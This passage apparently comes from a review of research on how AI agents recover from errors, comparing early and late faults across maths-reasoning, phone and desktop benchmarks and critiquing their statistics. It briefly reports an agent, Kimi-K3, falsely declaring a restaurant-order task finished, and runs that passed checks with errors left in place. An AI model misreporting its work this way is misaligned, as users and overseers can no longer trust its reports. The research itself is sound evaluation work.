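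Excluding the trials in which the fault never fired also leaves only missing-tool trials in which the agent followed the expected route at least as far as the missing tool. The clean trials were not filtered this way. If agents on the expected route are more likely to finish correctly anyway, the exclusion makes recovery look better than it was. This bias would tend to be larger when the missing tool comes later in the task, for the same reason that the survivor effect favours late faults.

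Even without these complications, a modest timing effect would be hard to see. The 63.3% agreement between Kraishan's clean runs has a 95% confidence interval from 53.1 to 73.2%. If a fault ruined one in ten of the runs that would otherwise have matched, the recovery rate would fall to 57.0%, still inside that interval. Agreement also varied by model, from 84.4% for the standard version of Claude Haiku 4.5 to 41.7% for three of the others, so a comparison of early and late faults would have to include the same models in the same proportions for each.

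A study needs about 390 independent runs at each position to detect a drop in recovery from 60% for early faults to 50% for late ones, with 80% power at the 5% significance level. Kraishan analysed 379 timeouts and 374 corrupted values. Splitting either group into early and late halves would leave fewer than 200 runs in each half, and these are not independent because the same 24 tasks recur.

Kraishan doesn't break the results down by firing step, but has released the full trajectories, so other researchers could. Their comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of timing, because the step at which a fault fired depended partly on what the agent chose to do. A stronger design would plant every fault type at both early and late steps of the same tasks. It would also record where each fault was due and where it fired, so that an analysis could include runs in which the fault never fired.

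### Errors at the end of a chain of reasoning

A fault's position is easier to control when a model writes out its reasoning and uses no tools. In *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) planted errors in solutions to GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems that take two to eight steps. They took correct solutions by Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with 7 billion parameters, changed one step, and had the model continue from there. For a numeric error, they changed a number by a small amount. For a symbolic error, they reversed an operation, for example replacing a plus sign with a minus sign.

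Errors in the last step reduced final-answer accuracy the most. In four-step problems, a numeric error cut accuracy by 14.64 percentage points at step 2 and by 51.69 points at step 4. Zhang and colleagues call this late-stage fragility and contrast it with the common belief that early mistakes are worst because later steps build on them.

| Steps in the solution | Step with the error | Steps left | Kind of error | Usual accuracy | Accuracy after the error | Drop in points |
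|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | Numeric | 95.75% | 81.11% | 14.64 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | Numeric | 95.75% | 66.19% | 29.56 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | Numeric | 95.75% | 44.06% | 51.69 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Symbolic | 96.19% | 78.28% | 17.91 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | Symbolic | 96.19% | 39.41% | 56.78 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | Symbolic | 98.85% | 54.88% | 43.97 |

These results don't include errors at step 1, where a model would be most likely to misread the problem. In a four-step solution, the earliest error is at step 2. The experiment therefore shows that the last steps are worse than those just before them, but not how they compare with the first.

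Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern by arguing that a model settles on a line of reasoning as it proceeds and becomes less able to revise it. But much of the effect arises because a later fault leaves the model fewer steps in which to notice it. Suppose a model is working out the cost of the office chairs. It multiplies 14 chairs by £60 to get £840, calculates a 10% discount of £84, subtracts it to get £756, and adds £40 for delivery to reach £796. If an experimenter changes the discount to £87, the model has two more calculations in which it might notice. If the experimenter changes the final £796 to £799, the model has no calculations left and may copy the wrong figure into its answer.

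A symbolic error at step 2 lowered the score by 43.97 points when step 2 was the last step, but by only 17.91 points when one more step followed. In both cases, the model had done just one step of work before the error, and the kind of error was the same. The difference therefore has more to do with the opportunity for correction than with a growing commitment to earlier work, although two-step and three-step problems also differ in other ways.

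The numeric results also fit a constant chance of repair. If each step after the error had a 46% chance of correcting it, the measured drop of 51.69 points with no steps left would shrink to 27.9 points with one step left and 15.1 with two. The measured drops are 29.56 and 14.64. Three measurements are too few to show that the repair rate is constant, but the pattern can be explained without assuming that the model becomes less likely to correct an error as the task goes on.

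Commitment may still play a part. A symbolic error in the last step lowered performance by 43.97 points in two-step solutions and 56.78 points in three-step ones. The model had no further steps in either case, so the number of chances to correct the error can't explain the difference. The longer chain might have made the model more committed, or the three-step problems might have been harder to check. An experimenter could test these explanations by varying the length of the working before the error while keeping the problem the same.

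Zhang and colleagues used their results to design ASCoT, a correction method that gives later steps a higher risk score and checks the riskiest ones. With Llama-3.1-8B and unshortened reasoning, accuracy rose from 86.2 to 86.9% on GSM8K and from 48.6 to 48.8% on a set of harder maths problems. These gains are small, and because ASCoT also fine-tunes the model and applies other checks, it is hard to tell how much the extra attention to late steps helped.

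*Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also found that errors at the end were worse, but it measured the quality of written medical reasoning. The researchers added erroneous steps before or after a correct chain of reasoning, and another language model judged the text for qualities such as coherence, supporting evidence and invented facts. On a scale from 0 to 1, chains with the errors at the end scored 0.477 and those with the errors at the start scored 0.540.

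No model had to continue from the errors, so neither figure is a recovery rate. When the errors come at the start, the entire correct argument follows them, so comparing the two positions means comparing a corrected mistake with an uncorrected one. Zhu, Tang and colleagues suggest that the judge may also give more weight to what it read last, or that a bad conclusion may undermine the reasoning before it.

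The scoring formula also makes the gap look larger. It passes a weighted total $S$ through the curve $V = 1/(1+e^{-10S})$, which is steepest near $V = 0.5$. There, a difference in $S$ becomes about 2.5 times as large in $V$, so the gap of 0.063 corresponds to roughly 0.025 in $S$.

In the same study, the end of the chain mattered most when Zhu, Tang and colleagues attached errors to finished reasoning, but the second step mattered most when they looked at how the reasoning developed. To study this development, they compared pairs of chains that were identical up to a certain point, after which one had an additional step. Adding the second step changed the quality score more than adding any other, with an average gain of 0.261 and the widest spread of results. A good second step set the reasoning on course, though a bad one could misdirect it.

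### From written reasoning to acting in an environment

An agent has more ways to catch an error than a model writing out a maths solution. After typing a wrong quantity into the order form, it can read the form back, and the next screen may show a total above the approved amount. A model that writes a wrong sum can find it only by checking its own working. Late errors should therefore do less harm in agent tasks than in the maths experiment if the agent can still check its result and has steps left to fix it.

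Early errors may do more harm in agent tasks than in maths problems. In a GSM8K problem, all the numbers remain in the question, a few lines above the error, so the model can recalculate from them. An agent may have read the relevant document dozens of steps ago, and may since have sent emails or changed records that correcting the figure won't undo. The small drop after an error at step 2 of a maths solution is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a wrong figure at step 5 of an office task.

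The findings of a vulnerable middle and a vulnerable end conflict less than they seem to, because the late stage covers many more steps than the last one. In a 30-step run divided into thirds, the late stage starts with ten steps still to go. With the repair and ruin rates used earlier, the chance of repairing a fault planted there is still 0.75. An average over the late stage would mix faults that the agent has time to fix with a few that it doesn't. Wang and colleagues could therefore find less damage in the late stage even if a fault at the final step did the most damage.

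The maths result should carry over most directly to actions that end a task. If the agent submits the order form with 41 chairs and declares the job done, it has no later step to correct the number. To test this, an experimenter would have to plant faults at the final action and compare them with faults of the same type planted a few steps earlier in the same tasks.

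## Replaying an agent's own early and late errors

Experimenters can choose when to plant a fault, but planted faults may not resemble the mistakes that agents make on their own. Replay starts from an agent's own mistakes. Lim and colleagues used it to compare early and late errors in phone tasks, and found that an error in the first few steps reduced success more than twice as much as an error after seven or more steps.

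### From a recorded error to a fault cost

The tasks come from *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2025), a set of 116 everyday jobs in 20 phone apps, such as creating a calendar event or texting a contact. Its software checks success mainly by inspecting the data stored on the phone, and typically allows an agent twice as many steps as a human annotator needed.

Lim and colleagues recorded agents attempting these tasks, located the first error in each recording and sorted the errors into three kinds. In an execution error, the agent acts on the right control but gets the wrong result. For example, one agent set a timer to 00:16:63 instead of 00:16:35. In a direction error, the action works but leads away from the goal, as when an agent looking for 29 October paged forward to November although the date was already on the screen. In a stagnation error, the agent repeats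 an action that has already failed, such as swiping a list that doesn't move.

People labelled the errors in 80 cases. For the timing analysis, Lim and colleagues used a larger set labelled by a language model, Gemini Flash 3.0. Gemini first looked for errors in ten screenshots at a time, then rechecked each candidate. This produced 312 episodes from 21 models, where each episode is a recording with its first error marked.

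Lim and colleagues then restored the phone and let 18 agents continue from four starting points:

- **Before the error.** The agent chooses its own action in place of the wrong one.
- **After the error.** The wrong action has already taken effect.
- **After one good action.** The software carries out the first action from another attempt at the same recovery, one that eventually succeeded.
- **After one bad action.** The software does the same with the first action from an attempt that eventually failed.

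Like Hu and colleagues in their desktop replays, Lim and colleagues give the agents no warning. They also remove any recorded summary that mentions a mistake.

The first two starting points share the same task, phone and earlier history, and differ only in the erroneous action. Subtracting the success rate after the error from the rate before it therefore shows how much the error lowers the success rate, with task difficulty and remaining work held equal except for the one step the error used up. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested desktop agents on 1,216 replayed cases in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, but all of these cases start after the error, so they provide recovery rates and cannot show this drop.

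An agent that starts before the error can still go wrong, and may even make the same mistake again. Suppose it repeats the recorded error with probability $p$. If its chance of success is $S_e$ after the error and $S_c$ after any other action, the measured cost is

$$\left[p\,S_e + (1-p)\,S_c\right] - S_e = (1-p)(S_c - S_e)$$

The measured cost is therefore small if the error does little harm, but also if the agent usually repeats it.

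### The timing result

The table groups the episodes by the number of steps before the error. The gains are differences in success rate, in percentage points.

| Steps before the error | Episodes | Fault cost, or gain from rewinding one step | Gain from a good action over a bad one | Second gain minus first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 116 | 8.76 | −1.01 | −9.8 |
| 4 to 6 | 100 | 7.67 | 7.55 | −0.1 |
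| 7 or more | 96 | 3.41 | 5.86 | +2.4 |

After an early error, rewinding helped far more than supplying an action, while after a late one supplying an action helped slightly more. The difference between the two remedies shifted by 12.22 points from the earliest group to the latest (95% interval 4.1 to 20.8). Of those points, 5.35 came from later faults doing less harm and 6.87 from good actions helping more. The gain from a good action was highest in the middle group rather than rising steadily. It was measured in only 196 of the episodes, because the others lacked either a good or a bad action.

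The published interval is for the combined shift, and the evidence for each part is weaker. All 18 agents attempted the same episodes, so their results are correlated, and Lim and colleagues estimate that the effective sample size for fault cost is only 39% of the nominal size. If the two starting points give different outcomes in a quarter of the pairs, which roughly reproduces the published interval, the fall in fault cost has a standard error of about 2.6 points. The fall of 5.35 points is about twice that, so the evidence that late errors do less harm is borderline. The rise in the gain from a good action is similarly uncertain.

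An experiment with failed tool calls also found that rollback helped more after early faults. *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) compares rollback, which returns the conversation and tools to the start of the interrupted turn, with resuming from just before the failed call while keeping the error notice. Rollback used 22.5% less energy per successful goal after early failures but only 3.6% less after late ones. The 95% intervals overlap heavily (1.1 to 42.6% for early failures, −21.0 to 24.5% for late ones). Energy per success also depends on how much work the agent repeats, so it doesn't directly measure the harm a fault does.

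### Why late errors might cost less

Lim and colleagues suggest that retrying takes little work and is effective after an early mistake, because not much history has built up by then. After a late mistake, the agent has many earlier steps in its context, and they think a single correct action helps it more than another try.

The number of steps needed to retry can't explain the difference, however, because rewinding in this experiment always undoes one action, whether the error came early or late. After a late error, the rewound agent still has nearly all of its long history, which could reduce the benefit of rewinding only by making the agent's second choice worse.

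This could happen if the agent repeats the error. Suppose the harm from the error itself, $S_c - S_e$, is the same whenever the error occurs. If agents repeated early errors 20% of the time, they would have to repeat late ones about 69% of the time for the measured effect to fall from 8.76 to 3.41. Lim and colleagues don't report how often agents repeated the recorded action.

The human-labelled cases also include starts three and five steps before the error, which allow a weak test of whether recent history draws agents into the same mistake. If it does, starting further back should help more. For five models, average success was 25.5% after the error, 34.8% one step before it, 34.2% three steps before and 33.5% five steps before. The test is weak because many errors came too early for a longer rewind, so 40% of the three-step cases and 68% of the five-step cases started the task from the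 beginning. The averages exclude Gemini Flash 3.0, which succeeded in only 7.7% of the five-step cases despite completing 40% of tasks from a clean start.

Telling the rewound agent what went wrong would be a better test. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) describes a system that rolls back just far enough to cover the likely error, then tells the restarted agents about the failed attempt so that they can plan differently. In the *AgentRewind* (2026) experiment, the agent that can rewind and the agent that can't receive the same record of the failure. If Lim and colleagues added such a record to their late episodes and rewinding then helped much more, repetition would probably explain much of why the original gain was small.

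Agents may also be more likely to repeat their own errors than those of other models, and most of the agents here started from another model's errors. In the human-labelled set, Qwen3-VL-4B recovered from none of its own errors, while other general-purpose models recovered from about a third of them. That comparison covers only nine cases, but it is a reason to be cautious about applying these results to an agent that rewinds its own run.

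Late errors may also reduce success less because agents in those episodes succeed less often to begin with. Six models with published scores on the 312 episodes averaged 40.6% success when started before the error and 33.8% when started after it, so the error ruined about a sixth of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded. If it ruined the same share at every stage, success before the error would have to be about 52% in the earliest group, 46% in the middle and 20% in the latest to produce the measured drops in success. Success could decline this way because late first errors occur only in tasks long enough to contain them, and long tasks tend to be harder. But an agent that starts late also has less left to do. Testing this explanation would require success rates for each timing group, and Lim and colleagues publish them only for all the episodes together.

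The labels could also make late errors look less harmful than they are. Of the steps the language model marked as errors, 90.8% were real errors. Even if the false labels did no harm, they would have to make up more than 60% of the late group to explain the fall by themselves, so the ordinary rate of mislabelling isn't enough. Missed errors may matter more, since the model found only 50.8% of the errors that people had marked. Lim and colleagues treat a missed error as a loss of coverage, but if the model misses an early error and marks a later one, the state "before the error" already contains a fault. When the marked error comes late, there are more steps before it where an error could have been missed.

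Stagnation errors cause a similar problem. Lim and colleagues mark a stagnation error at the point where repetition is established, not at the first failed attempt. An agent restored to just before that point sees almost the same screen as one restored to just after it, and its history already includes a failed attempt, so rewinding one step should make little difference. Stagnation accounts for 47% of the 312 episodes, and if it is more common in the late group, it would lower the late fault cost. Replay compares two starting points within the same episode, but the early and late groups may still differ in their tasks, models and kinds of error.

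### What a supplied action measures

Lim and colleagues measure the two remedies against different baselines. They compare rewinding with leaving the agent in the state after the error, but they compare a good action with a bad one, so the second comparison doesn't measure how much a good action helps compared with no help.

The human-labelled cases allow a rough estimate of that benefit. Of the 65 cases that Lim and colleagues could restore by replaying actions, 52 had both a good and a bad action available. In the other 13, no agent in the pool that supplied the actions had recovered. Assuming the six models with published scores failed in all 13, they succeeded in 31.7% of the other 52 without help, 36.2% after a good action and 34.6% after a bad one. A good action therefore added about 4.5 percentage points, or 14 successes across all six models, and a bad one added about 3 points, or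 9 successes. These gains are small enough that they may be due to chance.

The "good" label may also become more accurate later in the run. An action is labeled good if the attempt it came from succeeded, and Lim and colleagues point out that the label therefore describes the attempt, not the action. After an early error, many later choices affect the outcome, so a useless first action can easily be part of a successful attempt. After a late error, fewer steps remain, so the first action should matter more and the label should be more accurate. This difference could produce a gain near zero for early errors and a larger one for later errors, even if agents needed the same help throughout.

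An agent may also take a correct next action and still fail the task. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) restarted 12 models from the state just after an agent's error and gave them increasing amounts of help. In one of three environments, telling the model that it had made an error, or where, changed almost nothing in the cases with a known fix. Guidance on how to repair the error raised the number of corrections from 10 to 70 in 228 runs, but only 37 of those runs were complete recoveries. In another environment, 40 of 84 runs that passed the task's own check left the original error in place. Measuring a fault's effect only by such a check can miss damage that the check doesn't cover.

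### Checks across difficulty and length

Lim and colleagues compared the earliest and latest groups again within several subsets of the episodes. For each subset, the table shows how much the gain from a good action minus the gain from rewinding differed between the two groups.

| Subset | Episodes | Shift in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest quarter | 99 | 12.69 | 3.2 to 22.8 |
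| Second quarter | 68 | 7.86 | −9.5 to 25.2 |
| Third quarter | 69 | 14.84 | −4.1 to 36.5 |
| Easiest quarter | 76 | 20.39 | 4.1 to 37.3 |
| Recordings of 10 steps or fewer | 156 | 21.03 | 2.5 to 41.4 |
| Recordings of 11 to 16 steps | 54 | 18.38 | 0.9 to 36.2 |
| Recordings of 17 steps or more | 102 | 3.29 | −9.9 to 18.0 |

The shift is positive in all seven subsets, in 17 of the 18 agents, and in both halves of a random split. The interval includes zero in three of the subsets, so Lim and colleagues treat the subsets only as evidence of a consistent direction. The agreement among agents is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all attempted the same episodes. These checks also test only the combined shift, so they can't show whether the fall in fault cost is robust on its own.

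The shift is weakest in the longest recordings. An error after seven steps is close to the end of a ten-step recording, but it may be in the first half of a twenty-step one. The weak result could mean that the "late" group in long recordings contains many errors from the middle of the run, or that the effect doesn't extend to longer tasks. Telling these apart would require grouping the long recordings by how much of the run was complete before the error.

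Even the longest phone tasks are short compared with work that takes an agent hundreds of steps. Lim and colleagues kept only first errors that were still recoverable, so the results provide little evidence about permanent damage or several errors that interact. They also told the labelling model to discard a candidate if the agent soon returned to useful work, which removes many slips that agents correct easily. In the comparison of the faults' effects, the tested agent takes over immediately after the error, before any later work depends on it.

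## Recovery after more work has been built on an error

Unlike the agents in the phone experiment, an agent in ordinary use may continue for dozens of steps after an error before anything looks wrong. Hu and colleagues tested the effect of this delay on desktop computers by giving agents each task right after the step that caused the error or up to 25 steps later. Success didn't fall steadily as the delay grew, but every agent that completed any tasks after a 20-step delay completed a smaller share after a 25-step delay. Agents often noticed a problem but failed to repair it.

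### Errors that stay hidden

Many benchmark tasks are too short for an error to stay hidden for long. Hu and colleagues therefore joined tasks from MyPCBench, a set of 184 everyday computer jobs, so that the result of one job became an input to the next. In the chair order, for example, the user's instruction would omit the number of chairs, and the agent would have to find it through an earlier job. The median workflow combines three jobs, and Hu and colleagues estimate that a typical one takes 85 to 150 steps even with efficient tool use.

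For each workflow, software calculates the correct value at every stage. Comparing a failed run with these values helps locate the root-cause step, which human annotators then check. Experts also correct any unrelated mistakes earlier in the run, so the history contains only one root cause. This gives almost as much control as planting a fault, but uses an error that an agent really made.

The test set comes from 619 failed runs on 100 workflows. Hu and colleagues ran GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3 through APIs, and EvoCUA-32B, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and OpenCUA-72B on their own servers. In one run, a user asked Kimi-K3 for his usual order from the restaurant chain Sweetgreen. The agent failed to open the order history at step 3 and carried on without it. The error became explicit only at step 43, when the agent falsely reported that it had finished.

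The median error surfaced 17 steps after the root cause, and 78.1% surfaced at least three steps after it. Of the 602 errors that became explicit during the recorded run, 361 did so only at the final step. An agent that waits for clear evidence of a mistake will therefore often notice the mistake too late.

### What the agent inherits

Each agent resumed its own failed runs at takeover depths of 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 steps. It received no warning and could take up to 100 more steps. The test software also limits each task to 150 steps or one hour, and Hu and colleagues don't specify whether the replayed steps count towards the step limit. If they do, an agent that takes over after step 50 has fewer than 100 steps left. After an error at step 40, for example, it would have 100 steps at depth 0 but only 85 at depth 25.

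The time limit could matter more than the step limit. Hu and colleagues estimate that Claude Opus 4.8 needs 69.5 minutes for 58 steps after takeover. At that rate, a one-hour limit would stop it after about 50 steps, half the stated step limit.

Even with a constant 100 steps, the depths aren't equivalent. An agent that takes over at depth 25 inherits 25 more steps of work, some of which may be useful despite the error. In the chair order, it might already have a suitable supplier and the right delivery address. It can then spend more of its 100 steps on repair, which could partly offset the difficulty of an older error.

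One of the three outcomes Hu and colleagues measure is the awareness rate, the share of runs in which the agent recognises a problem in the earlier work. A language model judges this from the agent's first three passages of reasoning after takeover, so an agent that discovers the problem ten steps later would count as unaware. The agent doesn't have to identify the actual error, but general caution doesn't count.

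The second outcome is partial credit. Each task has a list of criteria with weights $w_j$, and the score is

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the run meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise. The score covers the full trajectory, so an agent can receive credit for work in the history it inherited.

Hu and colleagues count a case as fully completed if at least one of three runs meets every criterion. If the runs were independent, a completion rate of 20% would correspond to a success rate of about 7% per run. The language model that judges completion is slightly stricter than human judges. In a check of 80 tasks, it passed 15 and they passed 20, and it never passed a task that they failed.

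### Completion at each depth

The table shows full completion in percent. The last row gives the number of test states for all six agents together.

| Agent | Depth 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 20.1 | 24.3 | 20.9 | 20.1 | 25.5 | 18.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 0.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 11.6 | 8.6 | 7.4 | 11.8 | 23.1 | 9.1 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 6.4 | 6.1 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
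| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenCUA-72B | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Test states | 602 | 443 | 373 | 328 | 273 | 231 |

EvoCUA-32B's completion rate comes closest to falling steadily with depth. GPT 5.5's stays between about 19% and 26%, while Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3 have their highest rates at depth 20. The other two open models completed tasks only at depth 0. Partial credit doesn't fall steadily either. GPT 5.5 scored 65.3% at depth 0, 68.5% at depth 20 and 54.9% at depth 25.

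Hu and colleagues highlight the last interval, from depth 20 to 25, because by depth 25 the root-cause screenshot has left the 20-screenshot context window. All four agents with any success at depth 20 did worse at depth 25. But the same four had all improved between depths 15 and 20, so part of the fall may reflect unusually good results at depth 20. Between depths 15 and 25, GPT 5.5 fell by 1.2 points, Claude by 5.3, Kimi-K3 by 2.7 and EvoCUA by 1.4.

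The API agents failed less often on their first attempts at the workflows, which left few of their own errors to test. GPT 5.5 has 69 test states across six depths, or about 12 per depth, so its 6.6-point fall at the end is less than one case. Its rate of 20.1% can't be a simple share of so few cases, which suggests weighting or an error that Hu and colleagues don't explain. Claude's rates of 4.5, 5.3 and 7.7% match one success in 22, 19 and 13 cases, so its apparent improvement could come from a single solved case in a shrinking set.

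Even when the six agents are pooled, the difference between depths 20 and 25 could be due to chance. Together they completed about 12 of 273 cases at depth 20 and four or five of 231 at depth 25, assuming each agent's number of test states fell with depth in proportion to the total.

### When the cause leaves the context window

According to Hu and colleagues, awareness can rise while completion falls in the last interval because an error's effects become more visible as it spreads, but the evidence of its cause disappears from view. At step 30 of the chair order, for example, the agent might see that the total is too high but no longer have the mistyped cell in its history.

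GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 fit this account. Between depths 20 and 25, GPT 5.5's awareness rose from 16.2% to 21.0% and Claude's from 18.8% to 27.3%, while both completed fewer tasks. The other four agents fit less well. Awareness fell by 3.5 percentage points for Kimi-K3 and 10.9 for EvoCUA, and barely changed for the remaining two.

For most agents, awareness doesn't rise with depth over the whole range. Claude's peaked at 44.0% at depth 5, where it completed nothing, and GPT 5.5's peaked at 32.3% at depth 10. Hu and colleagues also exclude takeover points after the error has become explicit, which limits how many symptoms can accumulate. An agent at depth 25 may see hints of a problem, or clear evidence within its next few steps, but it doesn't inherit a history in which the error was already plain.

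The context window keeps moving after takeover, so its effect would also be more gradual than the comparison of depths 20 and 25 implies. An agent that takes over at depth 0 can see the root-cause screenshot for about 20 steps, while one that takes over at depth 15 can see it for about five. By depth 20, the screenshot is already at the edge of the window or just outside it. GPT 5.5, Claude and Kimi-K3 had their highest completion rates at depth 20, whereas completion should have declined up to that depth and then leveled off if losing the screenshot were the main obstacle.

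An agent that has lost a screenshot can sometimes recover the evidence by reopening the source document. Hu and colleagues also observe that leading agents often work through the command line and produce few screenshots. Running the depth-25 cases with windows of 20 and 40 screenshots would directly test how much the missing history matters. The error, the task and the state of the computer would be the same, so any improvement with the larger window would come from the additional history.

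### The gap between noticing and repairing

Hu and colleagues compared runs in which the agent recognised a problem with runs in which it did not. Averaged across the six agents, 15.6% of the aware runs passed the final check, compared with 12.2% of the unaware runs. Every agent had a higher pass rate in its aware runs, by between 0.4 and 6.3 percentage points, but most aware runs still failed. Some agents identified a problem but left the affected data unchanged, and others repaired only some of its consequences.

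The 3.4-point difference may not measure how much noticing an error helps. An obvious error in a simple file could be easier both to spot and to fix, so runs where the agent noticed the error would succeed more often even if noticing didn't help. But if agents mostly notice the hardest errors, noticing may help by more than 3.4 points.

These pass rates can't be compared directly with the completion rates by depth. One agent passed the final check in 34.7% of its aware runs and 31.1% of its unaware runs, although no agent's completion rate exceeded 25.5% at any depth. Hu and colleagues define completion in one passage as success in at least one of three runs, and if both measures scored runs the same way, that rate couldn't be lower than the average for a single run. The final check may be more lenient than the judge that applies the task criteria, or the completion rates may count only cases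 solved in all three runs, as they describe it in another passage.

It is also unclear why some unaware runs succeeded, since their agents almost always continued without revisiting earlier work. A few agents may have noticed the error later, after the three passages that the judge reads. Others may have needed only more steps to finish. Hu and colleagues label 12.7% of the errors as exhausted budgets, and an agent with a new budget might finish some of those tasks without repairing anything.

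An agent can also correct an error without any visible sign of recognising it. Duan and colleagues recorded recognition and recovery separately in ordinary desktop and web runs. Of the 725 errors that agents recovered from, 172 had no identifiable point of recognition. In one example, an agent kept switching between two product pages after it had all the information it needed, then chose the right product and moved on, with no mention in its reasoning of a mistake.

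An agent that is good at a task won't necessarily notice errors in it. Kimi-K3 completed 66.9% of the original MyPCBench tasks from a clean start, but recognised at most 18.5% of its own inherited errors at any depth. OpenCUA-72B completed only 5.1% from a clean start, but recognised between 14.1% and 26.1% of its inherited errors. The agents faced different errors, so these figures don't show which would be better at detecting the same mistake.

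Bu and colleagues make a more direct comparison in GUI-RobustEval, their benchmark of replayed desktop errors. GPT 5.1 recognised 33.9% of errors when working alone and 34.6% when Jedi-7B, a smaller model, located the controls for it to click. Yet its success rate at the start of the range was 23.4% alone and 55.8% with Jedi-7B. Much of that gap must come from how well the actions were carried out, whether to repair the error or to complete the rest of the task.

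In another experiment, Bu and colleagues had one model review failed attempts and advise a second model that was trying to recover. The review raised error awareness from 60.4 to 67.1%. Success rose from 42.9 to 44.3% when the second model did not receive the advice and to 46.1% when it did. This fits Dokme and colleagues' finding that, in one environment, repair instructions helped more than warnings.

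### Different cases at different depths

Errors that surface early or occur near the end of a run are not tested at greater depths. The points on each curve therefore come from different sets of tasks and errors, which can hide a real decline or create a false one.

Suppose a test has 100 errors, 60 that surface quickly and 40 that stay hidden for a long time. At depth 0, agents recover from 10% of the quick ones and 30% of the hidden ones. By depth 25, the sample no longer includes the quick ones, and agents recover from 20% of the hidden ones.

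| Invented cases | Recovered at depth 0 | Recovered at depth 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 errors that surface quickly | 6 (10%) | Excluded |
| 40 errors that stay hidden | 12 (30%) | 8 (20%) |
| All eligible cases | 18 of 100 (18%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |

The overall curve rises from 18% to 20%, even though agents' success rate fell by a third on the errors they faced at both depths. The curve can also fall when an error's age has no effect. If agents always recover from 30% of the quick errors and 10% of the hidden ones, it falls from 22% to 10%.

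Results from Kimi-K3's errors suggest that the choice of cases affects the real curves. Hu and colleagues gave the same states to ReRail-35B-A3B, a version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B that they had trained to recover from errors. Its completion rates at the six depths were 16.6, 12.6, 10.1, 11.6, 15.2 and 8.8%. Like Kimi-K3's, its rate fell up to depth 10, rose up to depth 20 and fell sharply at depth 25. Two different models are unlikely to improve at the same depths by coincidence, so the cases at depth 20 were probably easier. On EvoCUA's errors, however, EvoCUA improved slightly at depth 20 but ReRail did not.

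Comparing the same cases at every depth would show whether recovery gets harder as an error ages. The 231 cases at depth 25 should also qualify at every smaller depth if each replay worked, so Hu and colleagues could report results for just those cases at all six depths without new experiments. The task, agent and original error would then be the same at each depth.

This would still leave the difference in remaining work. An experimenter could control for it by taking the state at depth 25, correcting the wrong value and everything that depended on it, and running the agent from both versions. The difference in success would show how much the error hurts after 25 steps of further work. Repeating the comparison at depth 0 would show how this effect grows as the error ages. Hu and colleagues' published rates can't show this because they don't include matched runs without the error.

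### A steeper decline over the first five steps

Bu and colleagues found a much clearer decline, but over a shorter range. They tested depths of 0, 1, 3 and 5 steps after the root cause, using errors that 12 agents made on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks. The table gives success rates in percent for six of the 12 models they then tested.

| Agent | Depth 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 23.4 | 16.5 | 13.1 | 11.2 |
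| GPT 5.1 with Jedi-7B | 55.8 | 44.2 | 32.2 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 55.1 | 46.1 | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| OpenCUA-32B | 45.5 | 37.2 | 28.6 | 25.9 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 28.7 | 15.6 | 8.1 | 10.4 |
| RoTS-32B | 49.7 | 41.8 | 36.5 | 33.2 |

All 12 models did worse at depth 5 than at depth 0, losing between 33% and 75% of their initial success rate. But the meaning of depth 0 is unclear, because Bu and colleagues describe it in one place as the state right after the erroneous action and in others as a correct history. If the history is correct, the drop from depth 0 to depth 1 includes the harm from the error itself as well as any effect of the error's age.

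Starting from depth 1 avoids this problem, because every history then contains the error. Between depths 1 and 5, the models lost between 21% and 57% of their success, so the decline doesn't depend on how depth 0 is defined. Bu and colleagues suggest that the computer's state drifts further from the goal and that the recorded actions mislead the agent. Wang and colleagues also note in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that errors in the history can lower a model's later accuracy.

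Changes in the set of cases may be less of a concern here, because the benchmark's 1,216 test cases are exactly four times 304, which would fit the same 304 errors being tested at every depth. Bu and colleagues don't confirm this. If they did use the same errors, the decline they found is closer to a comparison on a fixed set of cases, which the longer experiment lacks, and the shrinking set of cases could be one reason Hu and colleagues found flatter curves.

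Agents that start at a greater depth also have slightly fewer steps left. Bu and colleagues allow 50 steps in total, including the recorded ones, so an agent at depth 5 has four fewer than at depth 1. That probably matters only in cases close to the limit. The two experiments also differ in their tasks and agents. The agents in GUI-RobustEval inherit errors made by other models, in histories converted to each agent's own format. An agent might handle its own recent mistakes differently.

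### Recovery training and the age of errors

Hu and colleagues trained ReRail on 8,577 examples of successful recovery. To create these examples, they had Qwen3.5-35B-A3B continue from erroneous states with hints that became more specific if it failed. The first hints identified the faulty step, and later ones added the conflicting evidence and then the affected data. If Qwen still failed, a stronger model took over. The researchers kept only continuations that completed the task and removed the hints before training so that ReRail would learn to find the error itself.

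On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's own errors, training raised awareness by 13.4 to 16.5 points at every depth. Completion improved much less, and only for younger errors.

| Takeover depth | Completion before training | Completion after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 2.7% |
| 15 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| 20 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 25 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

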